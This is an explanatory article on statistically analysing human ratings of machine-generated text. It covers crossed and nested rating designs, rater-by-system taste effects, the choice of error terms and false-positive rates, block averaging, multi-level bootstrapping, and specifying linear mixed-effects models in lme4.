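# Statistical analysis of human ratings of generated text: mixed-effects models, estimated marginal means and multiple comparisons

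## What a table of human ratings contains

In a human evaluation of generated text, people judge the output of a language model or another program that writes. Typically, a person reads a summary, a translation or a chatbot's reply and rates it, often from 1 to 5, for a quality such as fluency or coherence. Researchers collect a few hundred or a few thousand of these ratings, average them for each program and report which program scored highest. Natural language generation (NLG), the field that studies such programs, has long treated human judgement as the standard for checking cheaper methods, including the recent practice of having one language model grade another.

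Human evaluation is still widespread in research on natural language generation (NLG), and two surveys each found it in at least a third of recent papers. *Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026) searched 24,291 NLG papers for keywords and found human evaluation in 34% to 42% of each year's papers since 2018. Among the papers with human evaluation, the share using ratings of the 1-to-5 kind doubled, from 13.8% in 2015 to 28.7% in 2025, more than any other method it detected. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) instead found that human evaluation declined, from 51% of papers in 2020 to 43% in 2025, when 46% used a language model as judge. This second survey used language models to read the papers, covered only four conferences, and excluded tasks whose output a program can verify by running it.

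### One row per rating

Suppose two programs, A and B, summarize news articles and meeting transcripts, and several people rate the summaries from 1 to 5. Seven rows of the results, invented here for illustration, might look like this:

| Rater | Item | Dataset | System | Criterion | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | article 12 | news | A | coherence | 4 |
| R1 | article 12 | news | B | coherence | 3 |
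| R1 | article 12 | news | A | fluency | 5 |
| R2 | article 12 | news | A | coherence | 2 |
| R2 | article 12 | news | B | coherence | 2 |
| R2 | meeting 3 | meetings | A | coherence | 3 |
| R2 | meeting 3 | meetings | B | coherence | 1 |

Each row of the table holds one *rating*, which is one person's score for one text on one criterion, and the other columns record where the rating came from. Statisticians call this layout long format. The *rater* is the person who gave the score, also called an annotator, worker or participant in published studies. A *system* is whatever the study compares, which may be a language model, a prompt or a human author. The *item* is the input, here an article or a transcript. Each system produces its own output for each item, so two different summaries can come from "article 12". A *dataset* is a collection of items from one source or task.

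Long format takes more space than a table of averages, but it keeps each rater's individual scores. For coherence on article 12, R1 scores A one point higher than B, while R2 gives both summaries the same score, which is lower than either of R1's. The averages are 3 for A and 2.5 for B, and they don't show that the half-point difference comes entirely from R1.

Scores for different criteria in the criterion column tend to be correlated when raters give them side by side, as van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) note in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*. R1's 5 for fluency is therefore not independent of the 4 that R1 gave the same summary for coherence.

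### Crossed and nested designs

Raters and items are *crossed* when several raters judge the same items. In a fully crossed table, every rater scores every system's output for every item. *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) reports such a table. Eight language models each summarized 290 Bangla sentences in a few emojis, and three fluent speakers scored, from 1 to 5, how well the emojis captured each sentence's emotion. The table has 290 × 8 × 3 = 6,960 rows, with none missing. The three raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, a range of about one and a half points, while the eight systems' averages ran only from 3.325 to 3.667, a range of about a third of a point.

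Each rater scored all eight systems equally often, so a rater who tends to score high raises every system's average equally and doesn't change the ranking. A rater's preference for particular systems can change it. When Sadab and Sakhawat left out one rater, Claude-3-Haiku rose from third place to first. When they left out another, it fell to last and Mistral-Large came first. Gemma-3-27B, which ranked first on the full panel, stayed first only when they left out the third rater.

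Items are *nested* in raters when each rater has their own set of items. Many studies are partly crossed and partly nested. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, divided 100 news articles into 20 blocks of five and assigned three raters to each block, with no rater working on more than one. Each article had five summaries, four by programs and one reference summary from the dataset. Each block therefore held 25 summaries, and the study's 60 raters gave 1,500 ratings per criterion. Raters and articles are crossed only within a block, so if one block scores low, it is hard to tell whether its articles were difficult to summarize or its raters were strict. The systems can still be compared, because all five kinds of summary appear in every block.

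The comparison between systems would be weaker if each rater saw only one system. Van der Lee and colleagues mention that arrangement as a remedy for order effects, the changes in a person's scoring caused by fatigue or practice during a session. But a rater's generosity then affects only one system's scores. Generous and strict raters roughly balance out when each system has many raters, but may not when it has only a few. If the three Bangla speakers had each scored a different model, models of equal quality could have received scores a point and a half apart.

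### Likert items and Likert scales

Researchers often call a 1-to-5 rating a "Likert scale", which is usually the wrong name for it. *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) defines a Likert *item* as a single statement with a row of labelled answers, usually running from disagreement to agreement. A Likert *scale* is a set of such items written to capture one thing together, and the researcher sums or averages each respondent's answers to the whole set. To measure coherence this way, a study might ask raters how far they agree that a summary's sentences follow from one another, that its topic is clear throughout and that nothing seems out of place. A rater who answers 4, 5 and 3 gives the summary a score of 12 out of 15.

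Each rating in the table above is one answer to one question, so it is at best a Likert-type item, not a Likert scale. The same is true of nearly all published work that uses the term. Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers from specialist NLG conferences and found 37 in which the researchers said they used Likert scales. The researchers had combined the items in only one of those 37.

With several items per criterion, a researcher can check whether the answers are consistent, often using Cronbach's alpha, which is impossible with a single item. Adding the items together also gives a finer scale, since five 7-point items give totals from 5 to 35, or 31 possible values instead of 7. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend several items per criterion because they doubt that a single rating can capture anything as complex as fluency. Only a third of the papers they reviewed reported the number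 of items, and the most common number among those was one. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such single answers can be averaged across raters, since averaging treats the steps between them as equal.

### From averages to a test

A difference between two averages is weak evidence on its own, because another round of ratings would have produced different averages. Statisticians start from the *variance*, which is roughly the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. The ratings 2, 3, 3 and 4 have a mean of 3, and their squared distances from it add up to 2. Dividing by one less than the number of ratings, as is usual for a sample, gives a variance of 0.67. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance and expresses the spread in points on the scale, here about 0.8. The *standard error* is how far the mean would typically fall from its true value if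 someone repeated the study. For *n* independent ratings, it equals the standard deviation divided by √*n*.

If two systems have 100 ratings each, with a standard deviation of 1 point, each mean has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1, and the difference between the means has a standard error of √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. If system A leads by 0.3 points, its lead is 2.1 standard errors. The *p-value*, about 0.03 here, is the probability of a gap at least that large, in either direction, if the systems were equal (the *null hypothesis*) and the calculation's other assumptions held. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. The 95% *confidence interval* is the range of true differences that a test with this cut-off would not reject, here 0.02 to 0.58 points.

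A *false positive*, or Type I error, is a significant result where no true difference exists. With a cut-off of 0.05, false positives should occur in 5% of comparisons between equal systems. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a true difference. If A's true lead were exactly 0.3 points, a study of this size would reach significance only about 56% of the time.

Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) stress in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, written for the American Statistical Association, that a small p-value does not mean a large difference. With 10,000 ratings per system, a lead of 0.03 points would have the same p-value as the lead of 0.3 above. The p-value is also not the probability that the systems are equal. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests all the assumptions used to calculate it,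 including the assumption that the systems are equal. A small p-value can therefore mean that the systems differ or that another assumption is false. The worked example assumes 200 independent ratings. If three people supplied them all, the standard error of 0.14 is wrong, and so are the p-value and interval calculated from it.

### What the analysis has to answer

Readers of a comparison usually want to know whether the difference between the systems would recur with new raters and new items. The raters and the items are both samples, and their sizes can differ greatly within one study. The Bangla table shows how the ranking changes across 290 sentences but across only three people. Having the same three people score another thousand sentences would add very little information about what a fourth speaker would prefer.

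A claim about new raters also has to specify what kind of raters they are. Van der Lee and colleagues cite evidence that experts judge texts differently from general readers, so a panel of experts can at best represent other experts. But a publisher choosing a tool for its own three editors doesn't need to generalize beyond them, and may decide to measure only their preferences.

### How researchers have analysed such tables

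Most published studies report too little for a reader to settle the wider question. Steen and Markert found 95 human evaluation studies in 58 papers from 2017 to 2019 that introduced new summarization systems. Of these studies, 47 included no statistical evaluation. Eighteen used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests several means at once, and 16 used the t-test, which compares the difference between two means with its standard error. Six used confidence intervals, and the other eight used another method or didn't specify one. The usual t-test and ANOVA treat judgements as independent, so they can produce far more false positives than the significance level allows when the same people rate many texts.

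The reporting of the designs was worse. Only 26 of the 95 studies, and only six of the 49 that recruited raters through crowdsourcing, fully described who rated what. Steen and Markert illustrate the problem with a typical description, 100 summaries with three ratings each. This could mean that three people rated every summary or that 300 people rated one summary each. Both designs could produce the same published averages, but the first would sample the taste of only three people instead of 300.

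A more recent review by Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, covers a wider range of tasks. They read 284 papers by hand, all on generating longer texts, from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, and found "statistical metrics" in 9%. They counted only standard errors, standard deviations and confidence intervals, so a paper that reported a t-test and a p-value but none of these was recorded as having no statistical metric. A paper that reported only a standard deviation was recorded as having one, although a standard deviation describes the spread of the ratings and does not show how certain the difference between systems is. The 9% is therefore not comparable with the 33% of papers with some statistical analysis that van der Lee and colleagues found at two conferences in 2018, and the lower figure does not show that practice collapsed.

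None of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. The number of raters was missing from 23% of the papers and the number of texts judged from 15%. Steen and Markert could find no total number of raters in 58 of 95 studies (61%), so reporting may have improved. But Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information on a point, however thin, and coded only the first human evaluation in papers that had several.

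Papers that give numbers report small panels, with a median of four raters and 100 items in the 2018 papers and three raters and 170 samples in those of 2024 and 2025. In 83% of the 2018 papers that gave numbers, every rater saw every example. The typical published table is therefore much like the Bangla one, fully crossed, with many texts and three or four raters. Van der Lee and colleagues had recommended mixed-effects models, which are regressions that estimate variation among raters and among items alongside the differences between systems. Two years later, Steen and Markert knew of no earlier summarization evaluation that had used one.

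## Why ratings by the same person cannot be counted as independent

A rater who likes one system's style tends to like it across texts. Suppose system A writes short sentences and system B long ones, and people in general like the two equally. Rater R1 prefers short sentences and gives A about half a point more than B, whatever the article. A's average lead in R1's ratings will be roughly half a point after ten articles and almost exactly half a point after a thousand. The extra 990 articles make the estimate of R1's preference more precise but add no information about other raters. An analyst who treats all thousand as independent evidence will get a tiny standard error and p-value for a difference that reflects one person's taste.

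Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate the problem with an invented pet-food company. On each of 28 days, the company gives a cat one recipe in the morning and another in the evening. Only seven cats take part, each on four of the days. A t-test on the 56 meals gives p = 0.09 in favour of recipe 2, which would be mildly encouraging if each day had involved a different cat. Each cat eats both recipes, so a big appetite raises both totals alike. A cat that particularly likes recipe 2 is a bigger problem, because all four of its days favour recipe 2 for the same reason, and the next cat may not share its taste.

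A rater's strictness, like a cat's appetite, drops out of the difference between A and B when the same person rates both on the same item, and so does the item's difficulty. The rater's liking for A or B stays in the difference, along with noise. If *R* raters each judge the same *N* items, and no item suits one system better than another, the average difference has this variance:

variance of (A − B) = 2 × [ σ²(taste) / *R* + σ²(noise) / (*R* × *N*) ]

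Here σ²(taste) is how much raters vary in their liking for a given system, and σ²(noise) is the remaining variation in single ratings. Adding items shrinks only the noise part, while adding raters shrinks both. Statisticians call the taste part the *system-by-rater interaction*, and a mixed-effects model represents it with random slopes. A significance test compares the difference between systems with a measure of variation called the *error term*. If the error term leaves out σ²(taste), the test overstates how confident we can be that the difference would hold for new raters.

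### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists first debated this problem for words rather than raters. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and a researcher averages each person's reading times for the nouns and for the verbs. Testing the difference against the variation among the 50 people supports a claim only about other readers of the same 40 words. Researchers usually wanted to make a claim about nouns and verbs in general. In 1973 Herbert Clark, prompted by Coleman's 1964 work, named the mistake of basing that general claim on this test the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

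A factor is *fixed* if the conclusion covers only the words or people in the study, and *random* if they represent a larger population. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, argue that words and sentences must nearly always count as random, because a language has too many for any experiment to cover.

Clark pointed out that recruiting more people makes the error worse. Chang and Lane (2016) explain in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects* that if the analysis ignores variation among the words, the probability of a false positive approaches 1 as the number of people grows. Any 20 nouns will by chance be slightly easier or harder than any 20 verbs, and with enough readers a test will detect the difference.

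Chang and Lane show the effect in two small invented datasets. In each, three people rate three flavours of ice cream and three other people rate three flavours of cake. The six people's averages are the same in both datasets, so a test on those averages favours ice cream equally in both (F = 12.45, p = 0.024). In the first dataset, the flavours hardly differ within each dessert: the ice creams average 6.0 to 6.3 and the cakes 4.0 to 4.3. In the second, two cakes average about 2 and the third averages 8, as much as the best ice cream. Another cake like that one could have overturned the result. A mixed model that treats both people and flavours as random still gives p = 0.024 for the first dataset, but p = 0.384 for the second.

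Clark had no such software, so he proposed an approximation. The researcher runs one test across people (F1) and another across words (F2), then combines them into a cautious statistic called min-F′, which is F1 × F2 divided by F1 + F2. In the second dessert dataset, F1 is 12.45 and F2 is 0.97, so min-F′ is 0.90, close to the mixed model's 0.94. But many psychologists thought min-F′ too strict. According to Barr and colleagues, the field settled for requiring F1 and F2 to be significant separately, which still lets through too many false positives when the effect varies across both people and words. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations in which either test alone could exceed the intended false-positive rate at least tenfold in extreme cases. The simulations also gave some support to the critics of min-F′, because it was very conservative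 when the words varied little or people responded in much the same way.

In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny applied the argument to social psychology, where participants often respond to a set of photographed faces. They showed that ignoring either the participants or the faces biases the analysis, and offered mixed models with both as random factors as the general solution. In a later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), they suspected that many failed replications come from this error. They wrote that psychologists typically average over the faces and test across the participants. Researchers who evaluate generated text tend instead to average over the raters and test across the items, which treats the raters as a fixed effect.

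### One table, two F ratios

The Bangla emoji ratings show how much the choice of error term can matter. Sadab and Sakhawat first analysed the 6,960 ratings in the usual way and published a ranking of the eight language models. In September 2026 they audited their own work by reanalysing the same ratings, this time treating the three raters as a sample of possible raters.

Both tests use an *F ratio*, which divides the variation between the systems' averages by the variation expected from the error term. The numerator is the same in both tests and can be checked from the published averages. The eight averages have a mean of 3.505 and range from 0.18 below it (Grok-4-Fast) to 0.16 above it (Gemma-3-27B). Their squared distances from the mean add up to 0.0954. Each average rests on 290 × 3 = 870 ratings, so multiplying by 870 gives 83.0. Dividing by 7, one less than the number of systems, gives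 a *mean square* of about 11.85.

The denominator is usually the residual mean square, which measures the variation that remains after allowing for systems, raters, sentences and each pairing of them. Here it is 0.64, with (8 − 1) × (290 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4,046 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind it. Calculated from unrounded values, the ratio is F(7, 4046) = 18.62, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, so by this test the systems clearly differ.

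The other choice is the system-by-rater interaction. Each of the 24 rater-system combinations has an average over 290 sentences. Subtracting the value expected from the rater's general strictness and the system's general standing leaves that rater's particular liking or dislike for the system. Squaring these remainders, adding them up, multiplying by 290 and dividing by (8 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 14 gives a mean square of 20.25.

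| Error term | System mean square | Error mean square | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 11.85 | 0.64 | F(7, 4046) = 18.62 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| System-by-rater interaction | 11.85 | 20.25 | F(7, 14) = 0.59 | 0.76 |

The second result is easier to understand in points on the scale. The square root of 20.25/290 is 0.26, so a rater's preference for or against a particular system typically moved that rater's average for the system by about a quarter of a point. Averaging over three raters reduces this to 0.153. Even if all eight systems were equally good, the raters' preferences would therefore give their averages a standard deviation of about 0.153. The actual standard deviation was smaller, at 0.117. Squaring 0.117/0.153 gives the F of 0.59 again.

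Sadab and Sakhawat equate the residual test with the common practice of averaging the raters' scores and running a paired test over items. The tests differ slightly, because the paired test bases its error on how much the differences between systems vary across items. But neither error term includes variation in the raters' tastes, so both tests have the same fault.

Suppose three raters score two equally good systems, and their tastes and noise vary as much as in the Bangla study. A test that ignores differences in taste would find a significant difference between the systems in about 34% of studies with 30 items, 73% with 290 and 91% with 3,000. Collecting more items without adding raters would therefore make a false positive more likely.

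Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with Kish's *design effect*, 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of observations in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, cites it alongside Hurlbert's term "pseudoreplication", which means counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. In the Bangla study, each cluster consists of one rater's 290 differences between two given systems. Although the correlation between these differences is only about 0.096, the design effect is 1 + 0.096 × 289, or about 29, so the panel's 870 differences carry as much information as about 30 independent ones. Three raters could not supply the equivalent of more than about 31, however many sentences they rated.

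The changes of winner when one rater is left out, mentioned earlier, give a rougher view of the same instability:

| Panel | Top system | Rank of Claude-3-Haiku | Rank correlation with full panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters | Gemma-3-27B | 3 | n/a |
| Without A1 | Claude-3-Haiku | 1 | 0.55 |
| Without A2 | Gemma-3-27B | 4 | 0.90 |
| Without A3 | Mistral-Large | 8 | 0.62 |

Sadab and Sakhawat write in their abstract that the winner changes whenever any rater leaves, but it changed in only two of the three cases. The correlations in the last column are also inflated, because both raters in each smaller panel were also in the full one. Comparing the raters with one another avoids that overlap. Kendall's correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For the three pairs of raters it was −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00, so knowing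 how one rater ranked the eight systems would not have helped predict another's ranking.

### These three people, or people like them

Both F ratios are calculated correctly, but they support different claims. A paired test over items, with the raters held fixed, generalizes to other sentences rated by the same three people. This is the relevant test for the publisher with its own three editors. The test against the system-by-rater interaction generalizes to similar raters judging the same 290 sentences. Most published comparisons are meant to apply beyond the original raters, to readers who will use the systems on their own texts, so the error term needs to include variation across both raters and sentences. With 290 sentences and three raters, most of that error comes from variation across raters.

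In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni argues that many psychologists make claims about people, stimuli and tasks in general, but fit models with random effects only for participants. Researchers can correct this mismatch by adding random effects or by narrowing the claim, for instance by writing that these three raters preferred Gemma-3-27B.

This choice is still necessary in a fully crossed design. Chang and Lane report a belief among psychologists that using the same stimuli in every condition makes it unnecessary to treat them as a sample. They counter it with another invented dataset, in which the ice creams and cakes come in the same three flavours. When each person's ratings are averaged, ice cream scores higher than cake (p = 0.001), but one flavour is better as a cake and another is far better as ice cream. Treating flavour as a random factor raises the p-value to 0.18.

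An error term also cannot extend the results beyond "people like them". The three Bangla speakers were all university-educated and of similar age, as Sadab and Sakhawat point out, and a different kind of panel may judge the same texts differently. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) includes an analysis of 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for 100 articles, which both experts and crowdworkers had rated. Differences between systems accounted for 30% of the variance in the experts' scores for coherence, 34% for consistency and 24% for fluency. In the crowdworkers' scores the share was about 1%, no higher than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings did vary from article to article, so they were responding to something that all 16 summaries of an article had in common. Adding more crowdworkers of the same kind would not have brought the result closer to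 the experts' opinion.

The eight systems may still differ in quality despite the F of 0.59. With the interaction as the error term, the difference between any two of them has a standard error of √(2 × 20.25/870), or 0.22 points, and a 95% interval of about 0.46 on either side. Gemma-3-27B led Grok-4-Fast by 0.34, so the interval for its true lead runs from −0.12 to 0.80. We therefore cannot rule out a lead of 0.8, which would matter to most users on a five-point scale. (With the residual as the error term, the interval would be 0.27 to 0.42, which is misleadingly narrow.) The estimate of how much tastes vary is also imprecise, since it comes from only three people. With so few raters, the test will almost never detect a difference, and leaving their tastes out of it would hide this low power without fixing it.

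### How often the usual tests go wrong

Steen and Markert used simulation to estimate an error rate, which an audit of one dataset cannot give because nobody knows which systems are truly better. They fitted a mixed-effects model to the ratings from their summarization study to estimate how much raters differ in strictness and in preference, and how much documents differ. They then generated artificial ratings with all of this variation but no true differences between systems, so any significant result in these data is a false positive.

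Each simulated study had 100 documents and three ratings per summary. The designs differed only in the number of raters, from three who rated everything to 300 who each rated the summaries of one document. The researchers ran 2,000 trials of each design with both the t-test and the approximate randomization test, which repeatedly swaps the system labels at random and counts how often the shuffled data produce a difference as large as the real one.

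With three raters in total, the tests gave a significant result in about 40% of trials, eight times the intended 5%. With 60 raters, the rate was still about 3 percentage points too high. It fell to 5% only when each rater judged a single document and the analysis averaged the ratings for each document. The randomization test did no better than the t-test, although it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It shuffles the labels of individual ratings as if the ratings were independent, but a rater's preference would affect all of their ratings.

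The 40% figure depends on how strongly the raters in that study disagreed about systems, and it would differ for another task. Still, Steen and Markert chose 100 documents and three ratings per summary to match a common setup, and they based their simulation on real ratings of coherence and repetition. The results were similar for both.

### Averaging into blocks

Besides mixed-effects models, Steen and Markert describe a simpler solution that uses the 20 separate blocks in their study. In each block, three raters score each system on five articles. Averaging these 15 ratings gives one number per system per block, so two systems can be compared using 20 differences. Each rater and each article contributes to only one difference, so the differences are independent and an ordinary paired test or randomization test is valid. Because each block has new raters and new articles, the result generalizes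 to other raters and articles.

Averaging the ratings within each block reduces 300 ratings per system to 20 numbers. The 15 ratings in a block are not independent, and their average keeps the information they provide about the systems. Steen and Markert found that, with enough blocks, the randomization test on block averages had no less power than the mixed model.

The blocks have to be planned before the study begins. On many crowdsourcing platforms, workers rate as many texts as they like, so their assignments overlap and the ratings cannot be divided into separate blocks afterwards. In a fully crossed study, all raters and items form a single block. The Bangla ratings could at best give one average per rater for each system, and therefore three differences per comparison. A randomization test can swap the system labels of three differences in only 2³ = 8 ways. Two of these are the most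 extreme result and its mirror image, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25, even if all three raters strongly prefer the same system.

### Resampling people as well as texts

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty without a formula for the standard error. It draws a new dataset at random from the old one, with repetition allowed, recalculates the result, and repeats this a thousand times or more to see how much the result varies. Whether it accounts for raters' habits depends on what it draws. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, compared two versions. One draws a set of items and a set of raters, and uses the same raters for every item. The other draws new raters for each item, so a rater's unusual leniency does not carry over from one item to the next.

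Researchers tested both versions of the bootstrap on DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations with chatbots. They compared two artificial models. Model A's labels were a new draw from the human labels, and model B's were a similar draw with 30% of the labels altered at random, so A was better by construction. The models were scored on accuracy, meaning how often a model's most common label for a conversation matched that of a reference panel. With 5,000 labels, 40 for each conversation, the p-value was 0.019 when the bootstrap ignored who had given which label, and 0.045 when it kept the raters' identities across conversations.

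Both values are below 0.05, so a researcher would have reached the same verdict with less confidence. But the verdict changed when Pandita and colleagues made the difference between the models smaller by altering only 20% of model B's labels. The version that ignored identity reached significance with 25,000 labels, while the version that kept it did not, even with 50,000. They also found that, in a dataset of social media comments rated for toxicity in batches of 20, keeping each batch and its raters together raised the number of labels needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

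The dependence in these experiments is weaker than in the emoji ratings. The DICES raters judged conversations and never saw models A and B, so they could not favour either. Their general labelling habits were still enough to make the p-values too small.

For an ordinary table of ratings, the analyst would draw raters and items in the same way, recalculate A's lead over B each time, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. This requires a reasonable number of raters and a rater identifier in every row, which many public datasets lack. With only three raters, the bootstrap can produce just ten different panels, and in one draw out of nine the panel is the same person three times.

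## How to specify the mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model can analyse ratings that do not divide into separate blocks. It treats each rating as a sum of contributions from the system, the rater, the item and their combinations, and estimates how much each kind of contribution varies. The most common version, the *linear mixed model* (LMM), treats ratings as numbers with equal steps between them, which ordinal models do not.

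### The parts of a rating

With one dataset, the rating that rater *r* gives to system *s*'s output for item *i* is:

rating(r, s, i) = μ + α(s) + a(r) + b(r, s) + c(i) + d(i, s) + e(r, s, i)

- μ is the overall mean.
- α(s) is how far system *s* lies above or below that mean. The study sets out to estimate differences between these values.
- a(r) is the rater's general generosity or strictness.
- b(r, s) is the rater's particular liking for the system, the "taste" of the previous section.
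- c(i) is how well outputs for this item score in general.
- d(i, s) is how much better or worse the system does on this item than its general quality would suggest.
- e(r, s, i) is the remaining noise.

Suppose rater R1 gave system A's summary of article 12 a 4 for coherence. The overall mean is 3.4, and A scores 0.2 above average. R1 rates 0.5 higher than the average rater, and gives A a further 0.3 because R1 likes its style. Article 12 lowers scores by 0.4, but A's summary of it is 0.1 better than expected for that system and article. These add up to 4.1, so the remaining −0.1 is noise.

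The first two terms are fixed effects, and the others are random effects and noise. The model assumes that each random term follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and it estimates the variance of that distribution. For a study with several datasets, the formula in *lme4*, a widely used package for the statistical language R, is:

`rating ~ system * dataset + (1 + system | rater) + (1 + system | item)`

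The sign `~` means "predicted by". The terms outside the brackets are the fixed effects, and `system * dataset` stands for the effects of system and dataset and their interaction, which lets the gap between systems differ from one dataset to another. In each bracket, the right side names the unit and the left side lists what varies from unit to unit. The `1` stands for the intercept and `system` for the slopes. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) gives the same formula for ratings of generated text, but without the dataset, and leaves out the `1` because lme4 adds it anyway.

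### What each term protects against

The simplest model, `rating ~ system`, has no random effects and treats every rating as independent. Adding `(1 | rater)` lets raters differ in strictness. This matters most when the table is unbalanced. If strict raters score a point lower than the others, and they supply 60% of A's ratings but only 40% of B's, A's raw average will be 0.2 points too low relative to B's. With a rater intercept, the model relies mainly on comparisons within each rater, which strictness does not affect. In a fully crossed table, the intercept can't change the averages, but it removes differences in strictness from the residual variance. The Bangla raters' published averages imply a variance of about 0.57 for strictness, close to the residual variance of 0.64.

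The term `(1 | item)` does the same for items. If A happened to receive more of the easy articles, the model corrects for it. Otherwise, the term removes variation in article difficulty from the residual error. Another intercept, `(1 | rater:item)`, is useful when each rater judges several systems' outputs for the same item, because a rater who finds an article's subject dull may mark down every summary of it.

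Bross (2019), in *Using Mixed Effect Models to Analyze Acceptability Rating Data in Linguistics*, explains slopes with an example in which two people rate two sentences from 1 to 7. One person gives ratings of 2 and 7, and the other gives 1 and 6. Their intercepts differ by one point, but their slopes are equal because both people's ratings differ by five points. If the second person had given 1 and 4, the slopes would have differed too. When people rate systems instead of sentences, a rater's slope is the difference between their ratings of system A and system B.

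The slopes in `(1 + system | rater)` add the variation in raters' preferences among systems to the error term. This guards against the false positives described earlier, where a few people's preferences are mistaken for a general difference between systems. The slopes in `(1 + system | item)` guard against the same mistake when some items happen to suit one system.

The design determines which random slopes a model can include. According to Barr and colleagues, a slope needs several observations for each combination of unit and condition. If every rater judged only one output from each system, the model could not separate a rater's preferences among systems from residual noise, and a rater intercept would be enough. A rater slope would be impossible to estimate if every rater saw only one system, because no rater's scores would show a difference between systems.

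### Partial pooling and REML

A mixed model estimates each rater's generosity by *partial pooling*, a compromise between relying on that rater's ratings alone and ignoring differences between raters. Suppose generosity has a variance of 0.25, noise has a variance of 1, and one rater's average is one point above the panel's. After *n* ratings, the model estimates this rater's generosity as 0.25 / (0.25 + 1/*n*) points, which is 0.56 after five ratings and 0.93 after 50. A crowdworker who gives only three scores, all high, will therefore have little influence on the result.

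Software usually estimates the variances by *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the observed ratings most probable, but it treats the estimated means as the true ones, which makes the variance estimates too small. For example, the squared distances of the ratings 2, 3, 3 and 4 from their mean add up to 2. Ordinary maximum likelihood divides this sum by four, giving a variance of 0.5, while REML divides it by three, giving 0.67. With three raters, ordinary maximum likelihood would make the estimated variance between them about a third too small. Comparing two models with different fixed effects still requires ordinary maximum likelihood, because their REML likelihoods are not comparable.

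### Datasets, items and outputs

A study with news articles and meeting transcripts has two datasets, too few to show how much datasets in general vary. When a factor has only two levels, the estimated variance of its random intercept can be exactly zero. This happened in a March 2026 test log on win-builder (2026), a service that checks R packages, where a model of 180 reaction times from 18 people included a random intercept for an extra two-level factor.

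With so few datasets, the usual choice is to make dataset a fixed effect, as in the formula above. A conclusion that A beats B then applies only to these news articles and transcripts, and perhaps to others from the same two sources. A claim about summarization in general would need a larger sample of datasets and a term such as `(1 + system | dataset)`. A common rule of thumb is to treat a factor as random only if it has at least five levels. Oberpriller (2022), in *Fixed or random*, simulated factors with two to eight levels and found that the choice between fixed and random effects made no difference to tests of the overall effect when only intercepts varied. When slopes also varied, fitting them as random effects, and switching to fixed effects if the estimation failed, avoided overconfident results. Switching to fixed effects for raters, though, would limit the conclusion to the people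 on the panel.

If the model includes an interaction between system and dataset, then under R's default coding the coefficient for system B is its difference from A in the first dataset only, not its average difference across datasets. An analyst who overlooks this may report the result for news, the first dataset, as the result for the whole study.

Each article or transcript belongs to only one dataset, so items are nested in datasets and each needs its own label. If both datasets number their items from 1, lme4 will treat the first article and the first transcript as the same item unless the formula uses `dataset:item`. Items can't have slopes for dataset, but they need slopes for system, because every item has an output from each system. The rule for interactions in Barr and colleagues' paper covers only those with a factor that doesn't vary within the unit, which need no slope. Barr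 (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, later called this rule technically correct but inadequate.

Raters usually judge several datasets, and a rater may prefer system A for news and system B for meetings. To test whether the gap between systems depends on the dataset, the model therefore also needs a by-rater random slope for the interaction, written `(1 + system * dataset | rater)`.

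When several raters score the same output, d(i, s) represents the quality of that output. Suppose system A invents a quotation in its summary of article 12, and ten raters mark it down. Without this term, the model would treat the ten low ratings as separate pieces of evidence against A, although they all reflect one mistake. Estimating this term requires at least two ratings per output, because with only one it can't be separated from noise.

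Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so A might not invent the quotation if it summarized the article again. With one output per prompt, d(i, s) combines how well A usually summarizes the article with the chance variation in that one output. The comparison between systems is still valid, because both belong in the error term, but the study can't show whether A is bad at such articles or was unlucky. To find out, researchers need to generate at least two outputs per prompt, have several people rate each one, and add a random intercept for output.

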